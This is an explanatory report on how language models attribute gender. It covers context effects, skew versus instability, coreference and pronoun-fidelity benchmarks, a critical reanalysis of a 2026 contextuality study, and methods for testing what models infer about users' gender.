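# How stably language models attribute gender, and what this does to hiring, medical and legal decisions

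## What it means for a language model to attribute gender

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far, then adds one and repeats the process. Chat assistants run on language models, as do many tools that rank job applications or draft medical notes. English often calls for a gendered word when the preceding text doesn't indicate the person's gender. If a model has to continue "The mechanic told the customer that...", the next word may well be "he" or "she", even though the only information given about the mechanic is the job.

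A language model attributes gender when it treats a person as a man or a woman. It may do this openly, in a pronoun, a title or a form field. The attribution can also show only in how the model responds, as when two people get different salary advice though no gendered word appears. A cue is anything in the text from which gender might be guessed, such as a name, a job, a topic or a way of writing. Some cues are also proxies, meaning features other than gender that go with it often enough to stand in for it, such as a few years away from work to raise children.

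### Why the same text can yield different answers

The prompt is the text that someone sends to a model. The context is everything the model has to work from: the prompt, the earlier conversation, any attached documents, and the standing instructions of the deployer (the organisation that uses the model in its own decisions). For example, a model may receive a CV with a page of company instructions above it and three other CVs below it.

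A language model's answer depends on both the context it is given and what it learned in training. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is told one person hugged another and asked how friendly the two are. If Harry hugged Voldemort, a great deal of training text still indicates that they are enemies. If Susie hugged Alia, the model has only the hug to go on. In tests on Pythia, a family of small open models, context changed answers less for names that were common in the training data. Sentences that mentioned the person in question also changed answers more than those that did not. An unnamed mechanic is more like Susie than Harry Potter, because training supplies a general association between the job and men but no facts about this mechanic. The surrounding text can therefore plausibly have a large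 effect on the answer.

If the model gives "he" a probability of 70% and "she" 30%, sampling picks a word at random in those proportions, so about three runs in ten produce "she". A setting called temperature widens or narrows the gap between the probabilities, and at temperature 0 the program always picks the most likely word.

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the answer should always be the same. Horace He, in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), sent one model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses varied because computers round as they add, so the order of addition slightly changes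 the sum, and that order depended on how many requests the server was handling at once. After He rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 responses were identical.

Every test of gender attribution needs a noise floor, which is how often the answer changes when the tester reruns the same text. If rewording a prompt changes 5% of the answers and rerunning it unchanged also changes 5%, the rewording had no detectable effect.

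### Whose gender, and in which sense

A model may attribute gender to the person written about, to the user, or to the author of a document the user has pasted in. These may all be one person, as when a user pastes in their own account of their chest pain, or three different people, as when a recruiter asks for a summary of a reference that a former manager wrote about an applicant. Pronoun tests cover only the person written about. A model addresses its user as "you", which has no gender in English, so the gender it attributes to the user can affect a whole conversation even if it never uses a gendered word for them.

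"Gender" can also mean three different things. Stated gender is the gender given in the text, whether by the person or by a record. Legal or recorded sex is the entry in an official file, which the model may never receive and which may disagree with what the person says. Attributed gender is the gender the model treats the person as having. Take a man whose hospital file still carries an "F" from before his transition. If the model is given only his job and writes "he", it has guessed correctly. If it is given both the file and his own statement, it has to choose between conflicting sources rather than guess.

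Most tests allow two answers, man and woman, mostly for practical reasons. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, attributed their categories to the limits of the available job and text statistics. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Volatility*, kept to two for consistency with earlier work. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, wanted alternatives that were equivalent in every other respect.

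Tests that force a choice between "he" and "she" can't measure how models treat nonbinary people, or anyone who goes by "they" or a newer pronoun. *WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) also objects that pronouns are a feature of words, and that the 2018 work used them as a proxy for a social fact about people. When Rudinger and colleagues did include "they", the systems they tested often failed to link it to anyone in the sentence, possibly because "they" can also be plural. A forced choice also prevents the model from declining to assign a gender, which is often the best answer for an unnamed mechanic.

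### Early tests, 2018 to 2023

In 2018, Rudinger and colleagues tested coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. They wrote 120 sentence templates around 60 occupations. In one, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late". The pronoun refers to the paramedic whether it is "she" or "he". The test therefore measured invariance, which means giving the same answer when only irrelevant text changes. A rule-based system changed its answer in 68% of the he/she pairs, a statistical one in 28% and a neural one in 13%. These systems are now old, so the figures are of historical interest.

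The systems also exaggerated gender imbalances. Women were 38.5% of American managers, but only 5.18% of mentions of managers referred to women in a large text collection that the systems used, and none of the three systems treated any manager as a woman. Rudinger and colleagues caution that the test can show that a system is biased, but passing it does not prove that the system is unbiased.

Independently, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations. The three systems they tested scored on average 21.1 points lower when the correct answer went against the stereotype for the job. Over 80% of the people referred to by a gendered pronoun in the training text were male, so they added a copy of the text with the genders swapped and trained on both. Together with masking names and correcting word statistics,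 this reduced the neural system's gap on the harder sentences from 27.2 points to 2.1.

By 2023 the newer chat models had probably seen WinoBias in training, so Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, wrote fresh sentences and made them truly ambiguous. In "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", either person could be late. They put 60 such sentences to four models, three times each. With "she" in the sentence the models were on average 6.8 times likelier to choose the stereotypically female job, and with "he" 3.4 times likelier to choose the stereotypically male one. They pointed out the ambiguity only 5% of the time. (All three runs agreed in 90% of cases, so noise does not explain the pattern.)

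Two further findings have held up better than the ratios. First, when the sentence gave names, as in "Mary, the doctor", the models followed the names 97 to 99% of the time, even against the stereotype. They relied on the stereotype mainly when the sentence gave no other information about gender. Second, the models' explanations were close to worthless, so asking a model whether gender played a part in its answer is not a way to find out. One model took "he" to mean the professor and "she" to mean the teaching assistant in otherwise identical sentences, and justified both choices by the same rule, that the pronoun refers to the closest noun.

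### Skew and instability

All of that work looked for skew, a steady lean towards one gender across many cases. A system that writes "he" for a mechanic every time, whatever the surrounding text, is skewed. A system is unstable if the gender it attributes, or a decision it makes, changes when only irrelevant text does. For example, it might write "he" for the mechanic when the sentence before mentions that the customer wants his car back, and "she" when the customer wants her car back, though the customer's gender has no bearing on the mechanic's. This example comes from Kumar and colleagues, who found instability in all five models they tested.

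Adjusting how often a system writes "he" by the same amount everywhere can produce an even split only if the skew is the same in every context. If a system writes "he" for a mechanic 80% of the time in every context, lowering the rate by 30 points works. But if it writes "he" 90% of the time after "his car" and 10% after "her car", no single adjustment works, because the two contexts err in opposite directions. Lowering the rate by 40 points would correct the "his car" case, but the mechanic in the "her car" case would then always be a woman. A test that reports only averages would miss this skew, because the average is already 50%. Swapping genders in the training text, as Zhao and colleagues did, has a similar limit. It weakens the association between "mechanic" and "he", but the skew here comes from a pronoun that refers to someone else.

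Liu and colleagues quantified the distinction in 2024. They collected sentence frames from Wikipedia, such as "The [job] said that [he/she]", and measured how strongly a model favoured male or female words in each. With two genders, their formulas simplify to short expressions in p, the probability of a male word for one job in one frame.

- Total risk is the average of |2p − 1| over all frames. It is 0 if the model is always evenly split and 1 if it is always certain.
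- Bias risk is |2m − 1|, where m is the average of p over the frames.
- Volatility risk is the total minus the bias.

In an example from Liu and colleagues' slides, a model gave female words 88% probability after "The nurse found that" and male words 97% after "The nurse announced that". The probability of male words, p, is therefore 0.12 in the first frame and 0.97 in the second. If both frames are equally common, total risk is 0.85, of which bias risk is only 0.09 and volatility risk is 0.76. The model has almost no gender preference on average, but it strongly favors one gender in each sentence. Liu and colleagues also tested six jobs in ten frames on BERT, an early Google model, and found a similar pattern for some of them. BERT treated a stylist as masculine in some frames and feminine in others.

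Bias accounted for most of the risk across the 12 models tested. The worst, T5, had a total risk of 0.8703, of which 0.8691 was bias. ALBERT, the most volatile, had a volatility risk of only 0.0756. Instability can still matter more than these figures suggest. The formula counts volatility only when a model's lean switches from one gender to the other, so a job whose p swings between 0.6 and 1.0 scores zero. The frames also contained no second person whose pronoun could interfere. And the overall average doesn't show that a few occupations had far higher volatility than the rest.

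The result most relevant to later systems is that the chat versions of Llama 2, which were trained on human feedback, showed less bias but more volatility than the base versions. This training uses people's ratings to steer a model towards answers they prefer. A developer who measured only the average bias would have seen an improvement and missed the increase in volatility.

Skew and instability are both different from noise, so *Malice, inequality, instability, or ignorance?*, from the University of Illinois, separates sensitivity to context from the randomness of word choice. A system that assigned each mechanic's gender by tossing a fair coin would have no skew or instability and would score perfectly on Liu and colleagues' measure, but it would get the gender of half of all real mechanics wrong.

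### From cue to decision

Gender attribution matters in practice mostly because it can affect later decisions. For example, a CV mentions that the applicant captained a women's football team (the cue). A model summarises the CV and refers to the applicant as "she" (the attribution). A second model then scores the applicant based on the summary (the decision). Nothing in the summary shows whether the applicant stated their gender or the first model guessed it.

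A model can attribute gender without letting it affect the decision. It may write "she" and give exactly the score it would have given a man. A model that marks down career breaks may also lower women's scores without treating anyone as a woman, because the break works as a proxy. So even a well-made pronoun test gives evidence about attribution but doesn't show whether gender affects the decision. Liu and colleagues cite several reports that associations inside a model's word representations correlate only weakly or inconsistently with bias in practical tasks. Measuring how a gender cue affects decisions takes a paired test, which runs the same case twice with only that cue changed and counts how often the decision changes.

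The simplest harm is an incorrect record, which can occur without any decision. If a referral letter calls a woman "he" and the next clinic copies it, she has to get the record corrected. If a model leans the same way across many cases and this affects the score, the skew also harms a group, because women or men get worse decisions overall.

Unstable gender attribution can harm individual applicants even when the selection rates for women and men don't change. Suppose a company accepts 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. Someone then rewords an irrelevant line in the model's instructions, which changes the model's guesses about some applicants' gender, and their scores change too. The company again accepts 50 women and 50 men, but ten of the women and ten of the men have lost their places to others of the same gender. Comparing selection rates would not reveal this harm, because the rates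 are the same before and after the rewording.

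## Testing whether irrelevant context changes the attributed gender

Averages can hide instability, so a test for it keeps one sentence fixed, changes only the surrounding text, and records whether the model's answer changes. Kumar and colleagues published such a test in March 2026 and revised it in June. Their main result clearly shows that a pronoun referring to somebody else changes the gender that models attribute. Their most striking figure, that 19 to 52% of cases show a dependence on context beyond simple repetition, is much less certain.

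### The procedure

The sentences come from WinoPron, the 2024 dataset that corrected and extended Rudinger and colleagues' templates. Each of its 360 templates mentions two people, one by their job (such as a technician) and one by their part in the scene (such as a customer), and has a single pronoun that can refer to only one of them. The templates form 180 pairs, and in each pair the pronoun refers to the person identified by their job in one template and to the other person in the second.

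Kumar and colleagues replaced the pronoun with a blank and asked the model to choose between two pronouns. One template reads "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash", with "she" and "he" as the options. It is the customer who pays, and the sentence gives no hint of the customer's gender, so a model with no skew would choose each pronoun half the time. They ran every template in five settings:

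- **No prime.** The sentence stands alone.
- **Feminine prime.** The other sentence of the pair comes first, with a feminine pronoun filled in: "The technician told the customer she had finished the repair."
- **Masculine prime.** The same sentence comes first, with "he".
- **Two unrelated primes.** "The sky is blue" comes first in one setting and "North is south" in the other.

An invariant model would give the same answer in all five cases. The unrelated sentences are a control. If adding "The sky is blue" changed the answers as much as adding a sentence with a gendered pronoun, the cause would be the extra sentence rather than the pronoun's gender.

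Models also tend to favour an option because of its place in a list, so half the runs offered "she" first and half offered "he" first. Each model gave at least 200 valid answers per template and setting at temperature 0.5, or at least 360,000 in total. Even with 200 runs, a model whose true rate of "she" is 50% can easily have a measured rate anywhere between 43% and 57%.

The five models were OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, Microsoft's Phi-4, Google's Gemma 3 12B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. They have about 7 to 22 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All are open models that run on a single graphics processor. Kumar and colleagues chose them partly because hospitals, courts and public agencies often need to keep data on their own machines.

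### How far the answers moved

Without a prime, GPT-OSS was close to an even split. Phi-4, Gemma and Qwen leaned masculine, and Llama leaned slightly feminine. After a feminine prime, all five models chose the feminine pronoun more often. After a masculine prime, most chose the feminine pronoun slightly less often, and GPT-OSS much less often. The models tended to repeat the gender they had just seen, even though it was a different person's.

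Kumar and colleagues note that earlier work found the opposite pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which tended to give the second person the other gender. A tester should therefore check for shifts in both directions, because copying and reversing could cancel out in the average.

To measure the size of the change in each template, Kumar and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Let q be the rate of "she" without a prime and p the rate with one. Then:

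KL = p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If a prime moves the rate from 0.5 to 0.9, the first term is 0.9 × log₂(1.8), or about 0.76, and the second is 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about −0.23. Their sum, the divergence, is about 0.53 bits. A bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin, and a move from 0.5 to 1 is exactly one bit. If the prime has no effect, p equals q and the divergence is 0.

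Shifts of equal distance can have different divergences. A move from 0.1 to 0.5 is also 40 points, but its divergence is about 0.74 bits, because "she" was a rare answer before the prime and is now a common one. If the model never chose "she" without a prime and sometimes does with one, the divergence is infinite, and a tester has to exclude the template or add a small constant to the counts. Divergence has a noise floor too, since two batches of 200 runs of the same prompt would differ by about 0.007 bits on average.

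Feminine primes shifted the answers more than masculine primes did in all five models. In the three models that leaned masculine, this may only be because masculine primes had less room to shift the answers, but that explanation doesn't fit Llama. In every model except Llama, both gendered primes also shifted the answers more than unrelated sentences did. Part of Llama's apparent response to gender may therefore be a response to any preceding sentence.

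### What predicted the pronoun

If models fill the blank from stereotypes, they should use "she" more often for roles that people consider more feminine. Kumar and colleagues had human femininity ratings for the roles in 279 of the 360 templates. They used ratings instead of employment statistics because half the roles, such as customer, are not jobs.

Without a prime, the ratings correlated with the models' choices in every model except Gemma. With a gendered prime, the correlation remained only in Llama after a masculine prime, and it was weaker than before. Kotek and colleagues had found in 2023 that models stop following the stereotype when the sentence supplies a name, but here they stopped following it when given information about somebody else.

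A stereotype may still influence the model even when the correlation disappears. If a feminine prime pushes nearly every template close to 100% "she", little variation remains for the ratings to correlate with. Comparing several possible predictors is therefore more informative. Kumar and colleagues did this using mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a model writes "she" 90% of the time after a feminine prime and 20% of the time after a masculine one, knowing the prime reduces uncertainty about the pronoun by about 0.4 bits; if the prime makes no difference, the reduction is zero.

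They compared five features of the prompt: the priming pronoun, the femininity rating, whether the person had a job or another role, the grammatical form of the pronoun, and the order of the two options. When the prompt included a prime, the priming pronoun was the most informative feature in most models, by a wide margin in GPT-OSS. Its effect was weakest in Llama, but even there it was more informative than the femininity rating.

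Without a prime, the model's choice generally depended more on whether "she" or "he" was listed first than on whether the person was a nurse or a mechanic. A tester who always lists "he" first will therefore mistake part of this order effect for gender bias. Balancing the order corrects the average but can hide the effect, because a model that picks the first pronoun 80% of the time will still choose "she" 50% of the time overall. It is sensible to balance the order and also report the results for each order separately.

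### The contextuality score

These results leave open whether each model has one constant habit, such as repeating the last pronoun with a certain strength, or whether the link between the two pronouns depends on the particular sentences. Kumar and colleagues tried to settle this with a theory called Contextuality-by-Default. The idea of contextuality comes from logic by way of quantum physics, but no physics is needed to follow it. (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, had already looked for contextuality in language models, using a different branch of the mathematics.)

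Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015), in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, analysed a Gallup survey that asked whether many white people dislike black people, and whether many black people dislike white people. About 500 respondents heard the questions in one order and about 500 in the other. For the question about white people, 42% answered yes when it came first and 54% when it came second. For the question about black people, the figures were 46% and 56%. The order shifted the answers to each question but hardly changed how the two answers went together, since 82% of respondents gave matching answers in one order and 80% in the other. The poll therefore gives no evidence of contextuality.

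*Contextuality-by-Default* (Dzhafarov, Kujala and Cervantes, 2015) gives the exact definition of contextuality. It can be pictured as a deck of cards, one for each run, where each card fixes in advance the answers to both questions in both orders. The deck must reproduce all the observed percentages and keep each question's answer the same in the two orders as often as the averages allow. The system is noncontextual if such a deck can exist and contextual if it can't. For example, two questions might each get 50% yes in either order, with answers that always match in one order and always differ in the other. Because the averages are the same in both orders, every card has to keep each question's answer the same in both. The two answers then can't match in one order and differ in the other, so no deck works and the system is contextual.

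For two questions in two orders, the test reduces to one line:

score = |difference between the two correlations| − (shift in the first average + shift in the second average)

A system is contextual if the score is above 0. The Gallup poll scores −0.41.

Now apply it to the technician and the customer. In the repair-first order, the repair sentence comes first with the technician's pronoun filled in, and the model fills in the customer's. In the cash-first order, the cash sentence comes first with the customer's pronoun filled in, and the model fills in the technician's. Half the primes are feminine and half masculine. Suppose the model chooses "she" at these rates:

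| Order | After "she" | After "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Repair first (model fills in the customer) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Cash first (model fills in the technician) | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The correlation is the share of runs in which the two pronouns match, minus the share in which they differ. In the repair-first order, they match 90% of the time after "she" and 80% after "he", or 85% overall, so the correlation is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. In the cash-first order, they match 60% of the time after "she" and 50% after "he", or 55% overall, so the correlation is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, which is 0.6 lower.

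The average for each person is the share of "she" minus the share of "he". The technician's average is 0 in the repair-first order, because the tester split the primes evenly, and rises to 0.1 in the cash-first order, where the model chose "she" 55% of the time. The customer's average falls from 0.1 to 0. Each average shifts by 0.1, so the score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the pair counts as contextual.

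Kumar and colleagues report that the share of the 180 pairs with scores above 0 ranged from 19% in Qwen to 52% in Phi-4. The affected pairs also varied between models. Apart from comparisons with Phi-4, the overlap between two models was mostly below 40%. A list of problem sentences for one model would therefore be a poor guide to another, so a deployer who changes models has to test again.

If the figures hold, a fixed correction would fail even if it took the priming pronoun into account. In the example above, the rate after "she" is 40 points too high for the customer and 10 points too high for the technician. A rule such as "after a feminine pronoun, lower the rate by 25 points" would be wrong for both. This follows from the four rates in the table, whatever the score.

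Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala examined 73 pairs of poll questions and found only six scores above 0. Five were well within the range of chance, and one mildly suspicious result among 73 was not surprising. Later experiments did find contextuality in people. A rate of 19 to 52% in language models would be much higher than in the polls, which is a reason to examine closely how the score behaves.

### Repetition of unequal strength

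Kumar and colleagues conclude in their abstract that simple repetition of the pronoun cannot explain the dependence, but this holds only for repetition that is equally strong in both orders.

Suppose a model only copies. In both orders it chooses "she" 90% of the time after "she" and 10% of the time after "he". Both correlations are 0.8, the averages are 0, and the score is correctly 0. Now suppose it copies less in the cash-first order, with rates of 60% and 40%. The correlation for that order falls to 0.2, the averages stay at 0, and the score rises to 0.6, which is higher than in the worked example, even though the model is still only copying. The body of the paper specifies a "uniform" tendency to repeat, but the abstract omits that word.

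Uneven copying could have ordinary causes. A model might copy a pronoun more readily when it has no strong stereotype about the second person, or when the two pronouns occupy similar places in their sentences. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models may be "actively constructing" their inferences from other people's pronouns. They may be right, but a positive score is not evidence for that explanation over uneven copying. Dzhafarov, Kujala and Cervantes call contextuality a purely probabilistic concept, and the score doesn't identify a mechanism.

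Skew also affects the score. If all four rates in the worked example were 20 points lower, at 0.7 and 0 in one order and 0.4 and 0.3 in the other, the prime would have the same effect as before. But both averages would move towards "he", and the score would drop from 0.4 to 0. A skewed model can therefore look more stable than an unskewed one that responds to the prime just as strongly. Ranking the five models by their percentages mixes skew with sensitivity to the prime.

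The score also depends on the tester's choices. In the polls, respondents answered both questions, but Kumar and colleagues filled in the first pronoun themselves and let the model choose only the second. Two of the four averages in the formula therefore depend on how many primes of each gender they used. If nine out of ten runs used feminine primes, the model in the worked example would score −0.16 even though the model had not changed. An even split is the natural choice, and anyone who reports the score should state the split they used.

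Kumar and colleagues' criterion is any score above 0, with no margin for noise. If a model has no lean and copies equally in both orders, its true score is exactly 0, but random variation in the four measured rates will push the result above 0 in about a third of pairs. More runs don't reduce that proportion, because the errors in all the terms shrink together. This is close to the worst case, since most real pairs have some lean, which lowers the true score and makes false positives rarer. Kumar and colleagues also repeated the analysis on GPT-OSS at other temperatures and report some consistency in which pairs scored above 0, which noise alone would not produce. Still, a score as small as 0.01 should not be treated as a finding.

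The order of the options makes the largest difference. In GPT-OSS, more than a quarter of pairs scored above 0 when the masculine pronoun was listed first, but only 3% did when the feminine pronoun was first. Qwen showed the opposite pattern. GPT-OSS's overall figure of 27% cannot be an average of the two orders, so it appears to count every pair that scored above 0 in either order. If pairs had to score above 0 in both orders, the figure would be at most 3%.

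### The formula as printed

There is a more basic difficulty. Write P(A) and P(B) for the chances that the first and second pronouns are feminine. Kumar and colleagues give the correlation as:

4 × P(A) × P(B) − 2P(A) − 2P(B) + 1

The standard formula, in Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala, uses the probability that both pronouns are feminine, whereas this one uses P(A) × P(B). The two are equal only if the pronouns are independent, and the test is supposed to find out whether they are.

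The printed expression factorises into (2P(A) − 1) × (2P(B) − 1), the product of the two averages. In the worked example, each order has a prime with an average of 0, so both correlations would be 0 and the score would be −0.2 instead of 0.4.

In fact no model could ever score above 0 this way. Call the two averages a and b in one order, and c and d in the other. Then:

ab − cd = a(b − d) + d(a − c)

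All four averages lie between −1 and 1, so the size of the left-hand side can't exceed |b − d| + |a − c|, which is the sum of the two shifts that the formula subtracts. Applying this formula to one consistent set of averages would therefore show contextuality in 0% of pairs for any model.

So the published percentages must come from some other calculation. One plausible explanation is a slip in notation. If P(B) meant the rate of "she" after a feminine prime, and not the overall rate, the product would be the correct joint probability and the results could stand. The other possibility is that the software combined averages from different sets of runs, in which case some or all of the positive scores would be artefacts. The published description doesn't show which happened. Anyone with the data could check the scores using four rates per pair and a few lines of arithmetic. Until someone reports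 that check, the 19 to 52% range is best treated as provisional. The shifts in the rates, the KL divergences and the mutual information don't depend on this formula.

### Whether the models could follow the sentences

Kumar and colleagues also asked each model comprehension questions about every item, repeating each question forty times. In one, the model had to choose which of the two people the blank referred to, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. In another, it had to state the gender of the other person.

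| Model | Pairs with a score above 0 | Identified whom the blank referred to | Identified the other person's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 52% | 74% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39% | 74% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 27% | 62% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 58% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19% | 45% | 36% |

These are poor results for sentences that are meant to be unambiguous, and they suggest a more mundane explanation of the main finding. If a model wrongly links the blank to the technician, and the previous sentence used "she" for the technician, then "she" is the consistent answer and the priming pronoun is no longer irrelevant.

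The table gives some evidence against this explanation of the contextuality scores. The two models that were best at identifying the person had the most pairs above 0, and the worst had the fewest. But five models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the scores have the problems described above. Repeating the main analysis with only the templates that a model reliably understands would be more convincing. If the priming effect disappeared, the solution would be to use a model with better reading comprehension. If it remained, a deployer would have to deal with it directly, for example by keeping unrelated people's details out of the prompt.

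For a person who gets the wrong pronoun in a record, of course, the cause makes no difference.

Kumar and colleagues also point out that there is no human baseline, so nobody knows whether people would keep their answers steady under the same test. People who had just read about a woman might also write "she" more often in the next sentence. If so, the models would be reproducing a human habit, which would change the explanation for their behavior but wouldn't make it acceptable in a hiring tool.

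The forced choice is a larger problem for practical use, because a model that switches between "she" and "he" when it has to pick one might write "the customer" or "they" if other answers were allowed.

None of the five models is a frontier model. The strongest public systems in late 2026 are far more capable, and better reading comprehension alone might remove part of the effect. But *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which studied contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour words merely because they have appeared in the context, found opposite trends as models grew. It concluded that scale changes sensitivity to context but doesn't by itself resolve it. Kumar and colleagues' figures therefore don't establish whether a current frontier model shows the effect, or how strongly. The same procedure can be used to test one, since it needs only prompts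 and repeated answers.

### When the text states the pronoun

The sentences so far didn't give the person's gender, so neither answer was wrong. Tests of pronoun fidelity examine a simpler ability, which is to keep using the pronoun the text has given for a person.

*Robust Pronoun Use Fidelity with English LLMs* (2024), which has the same lead author as WinoPron, Vagrant Gautam, showed that mentioning other people's pronouns can easily disrupt a model's use of the pronoun already given for someone. The test gives one person's pronoun, then adds sentences that use a different pronoun for another person. The model must then fill in the first person's pronoun. People find this simple, but a single added sentence sharply reduced accuracy, even in models with 70 billion parameters. A model could err by using the other person's pronoun or by falling back on its own bias about the role, and different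 types of model made different errors.

Those models are now old, so the result is mainly useful for designing tests. If a text contains only one pronoun, a model can score perfectly by repeating it, without tracking whom it refers to. A fidelity test needs a second person in the text to distinguish tracking from repetition. Real documents usually include one, as when a clinic letter mentions a patient, a spouse and a nurse.

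Later work has concentrated on which pronouns models can use at all. An earlier benchmark called MISGENDERED announced a person's pronouns and then left a blank for the model to fill. Its models, from 2023 or before, were right on average 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 31.0% for "they" and 7.6% for neopronouns, which are newer forms such as "xe". Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, ran an extended version, MISGENDERED+, on five models in July 2025. Without any worked examples in the prompt, the accuracies were:

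| Model | he | she | they | xe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 94.1% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 86.4% | 94.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 88.8% | 64.4% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 15.7% | 24.0% | 46.5% |

GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, both now more than a year old, had largely closed the gap between "he" or "she" and other pronouns, but Qwen-Turbo had not. DeepSeek-V3 used "he" only a fifth of the time when "he" was specified in the prompt. Since it is a capable model, it was probably having trouble with the format of the task. A few worked examples raised its accuracy to 77.9% for "he" and 99.7% for "they", which fits that explanation better than Tang and colleagues' suggestion that it had seen too little English.

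Worked examples lowered accuracy in some cases, although Tang and colleagues write that they helped everywhere. Claude's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 86.4% for "he" and from 94.1% to 89.0% for "she", and Qwen-Turbo's fell from 88.8% to 76.3% for "he". The examples may have distracted the models much as extra sentences did in 2024. The test can't confirm this, because its items don't introduce a second person with a different pronoun. For the same reason, a score of 99% for "they" doesn't show that a model would keep using "they" for someone in a letter that also mentions that person's sister.

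ProText, a dataset from March 2026, is used to test for gendering and misgendering in long English passages of various styles. Apple lists it on its research page *Gender Bias in LLMs*. The dataset combines names, occupations, titles and kinship terms with masculine, feminine and gender-neutral pronouns, so tests can include people left out by a choice between "she" and "he".

Tang and colleagues also reversed the task, giving models a sentence with a name and a pronoun and asking whether the person was most likely male, female or nonbinary. When a typically female name came with "he", GPT-4o answered "male" 98.2% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 98.8%, but Qwen2.5-72B did so only 52.8% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 41.7%. Claude had trouble mostly in this direction, since it answered "female" 91.5% of the time when a typically male name came with "she". The reverse task leaves out "they", and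 its scoring is debatable because it assumes that everyone who uses "he" is male and everyone who uses "xe" is nonbinary. Even without that assumption, the results show a risk for deployers, because a widely used model did not choose the gender the pronoun implied in more than half of the cases where a typically female name came with "he".

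## Testing what a model infers about users and authors

A model addresses its user as "you", so a tester can't count gendered words to find out whether the model treats the user as a man or a woman. The tester can instead ask the model, look for signs of gender in its internal activity, or compare its answers to men and women who ask the same question.

Each method can mislead because a model can infer a user's gender without using that inference, and can respond to a proxy for gender without inferring gender.

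### Asking the model

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions that contain no information about the person asking, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" They asked the models to state the person's gender, race, income, location and education. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 did so for almost every question, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most models that named a gender strongly favoured "male".

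The prompt listed "Male" and "Female" as the only options, so a high rate of guessing mostly shows that a model follows instructions. When Panda and colleagues told the models to avoid stereotypes and answer "Unknown" if they had no clear clues, the guesses about gender almost disappeared. The lean towards "male" is still useful to know, because an intake form with a required gender field and only two options forces the same choice.

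Panda and colleagues also tested whether the guesses affect ordinary answers. Three models answered each question with no gender given, then for a man, then for a woman. The neutral answer was slightly closer to the version that matched the model's own guess. When GPT-4.1 Mini guessed "male", for example, the average distance was 0.93 to the male version and 0.96 to the female version. These numbers are hard to interpret because on the usual scale, cosine distance, 0 means the same and 1 means unrelated, and two answers about mutual funds should not be almost unrelated. If the figures are similarities instead, the neutral answer was closer to the version for the other gender. Panda and colleagues report the same trend in the length of answers, which is weak evidence for their interpretation.

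Neutral questions have no right answer, so they can't show whether a model can tell women from men. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used real conversations whose authors had reported their gender, taken from PRISM, a collection of 8,011 chats between paid participants and 21 language models. The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to classify each author as male, female or nonbinary.

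Kimi guessed gender correctly in 58.6% of conversations, slightly better than the 49.8% it would have reached by always naming the largest group. The paper reports these figures as F1 scores, but with one guess per conversation, this version of F1 equals the percentage of correct guesses. Kimi guessed "male" too often. Neplenbroek and colleagues had switched off its step-by-step reasoning, and it might do better with reasoning on.

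A tester can also ask indirectly, which can help when a model doesn't state a gender outright. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested whether specially trained models had picked up the user's gender with 400 two-option questions whose answers depend on it, such as which range of daily iron intake suits the user. But this method still forces a choice, and some questions concern sex rather than gender. For example, a model that correctly treats a trans woman as a woman could be marked wrong on a question about the user's chromosomes.

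A model's answers to direct questions about gender can also differ from the text it generates. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared the two in eight models. Cooks were 16% male when the researchers asked about the role and 79% male when the models generated media content. Six of the eight models shifted significantly towards men in the generated content. The test covered characters rather than users, but a tester who relied on direct questions would have misjudged the models' output.

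### Linear probes

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts "woman" if the total is above a threshold and "man" if it is below. The tester fits the weights on conversations by people of known gender and then measures accuracy on other conversations. No person's conversations should appear in both sets, because the probe could then score well by recognising individuals.

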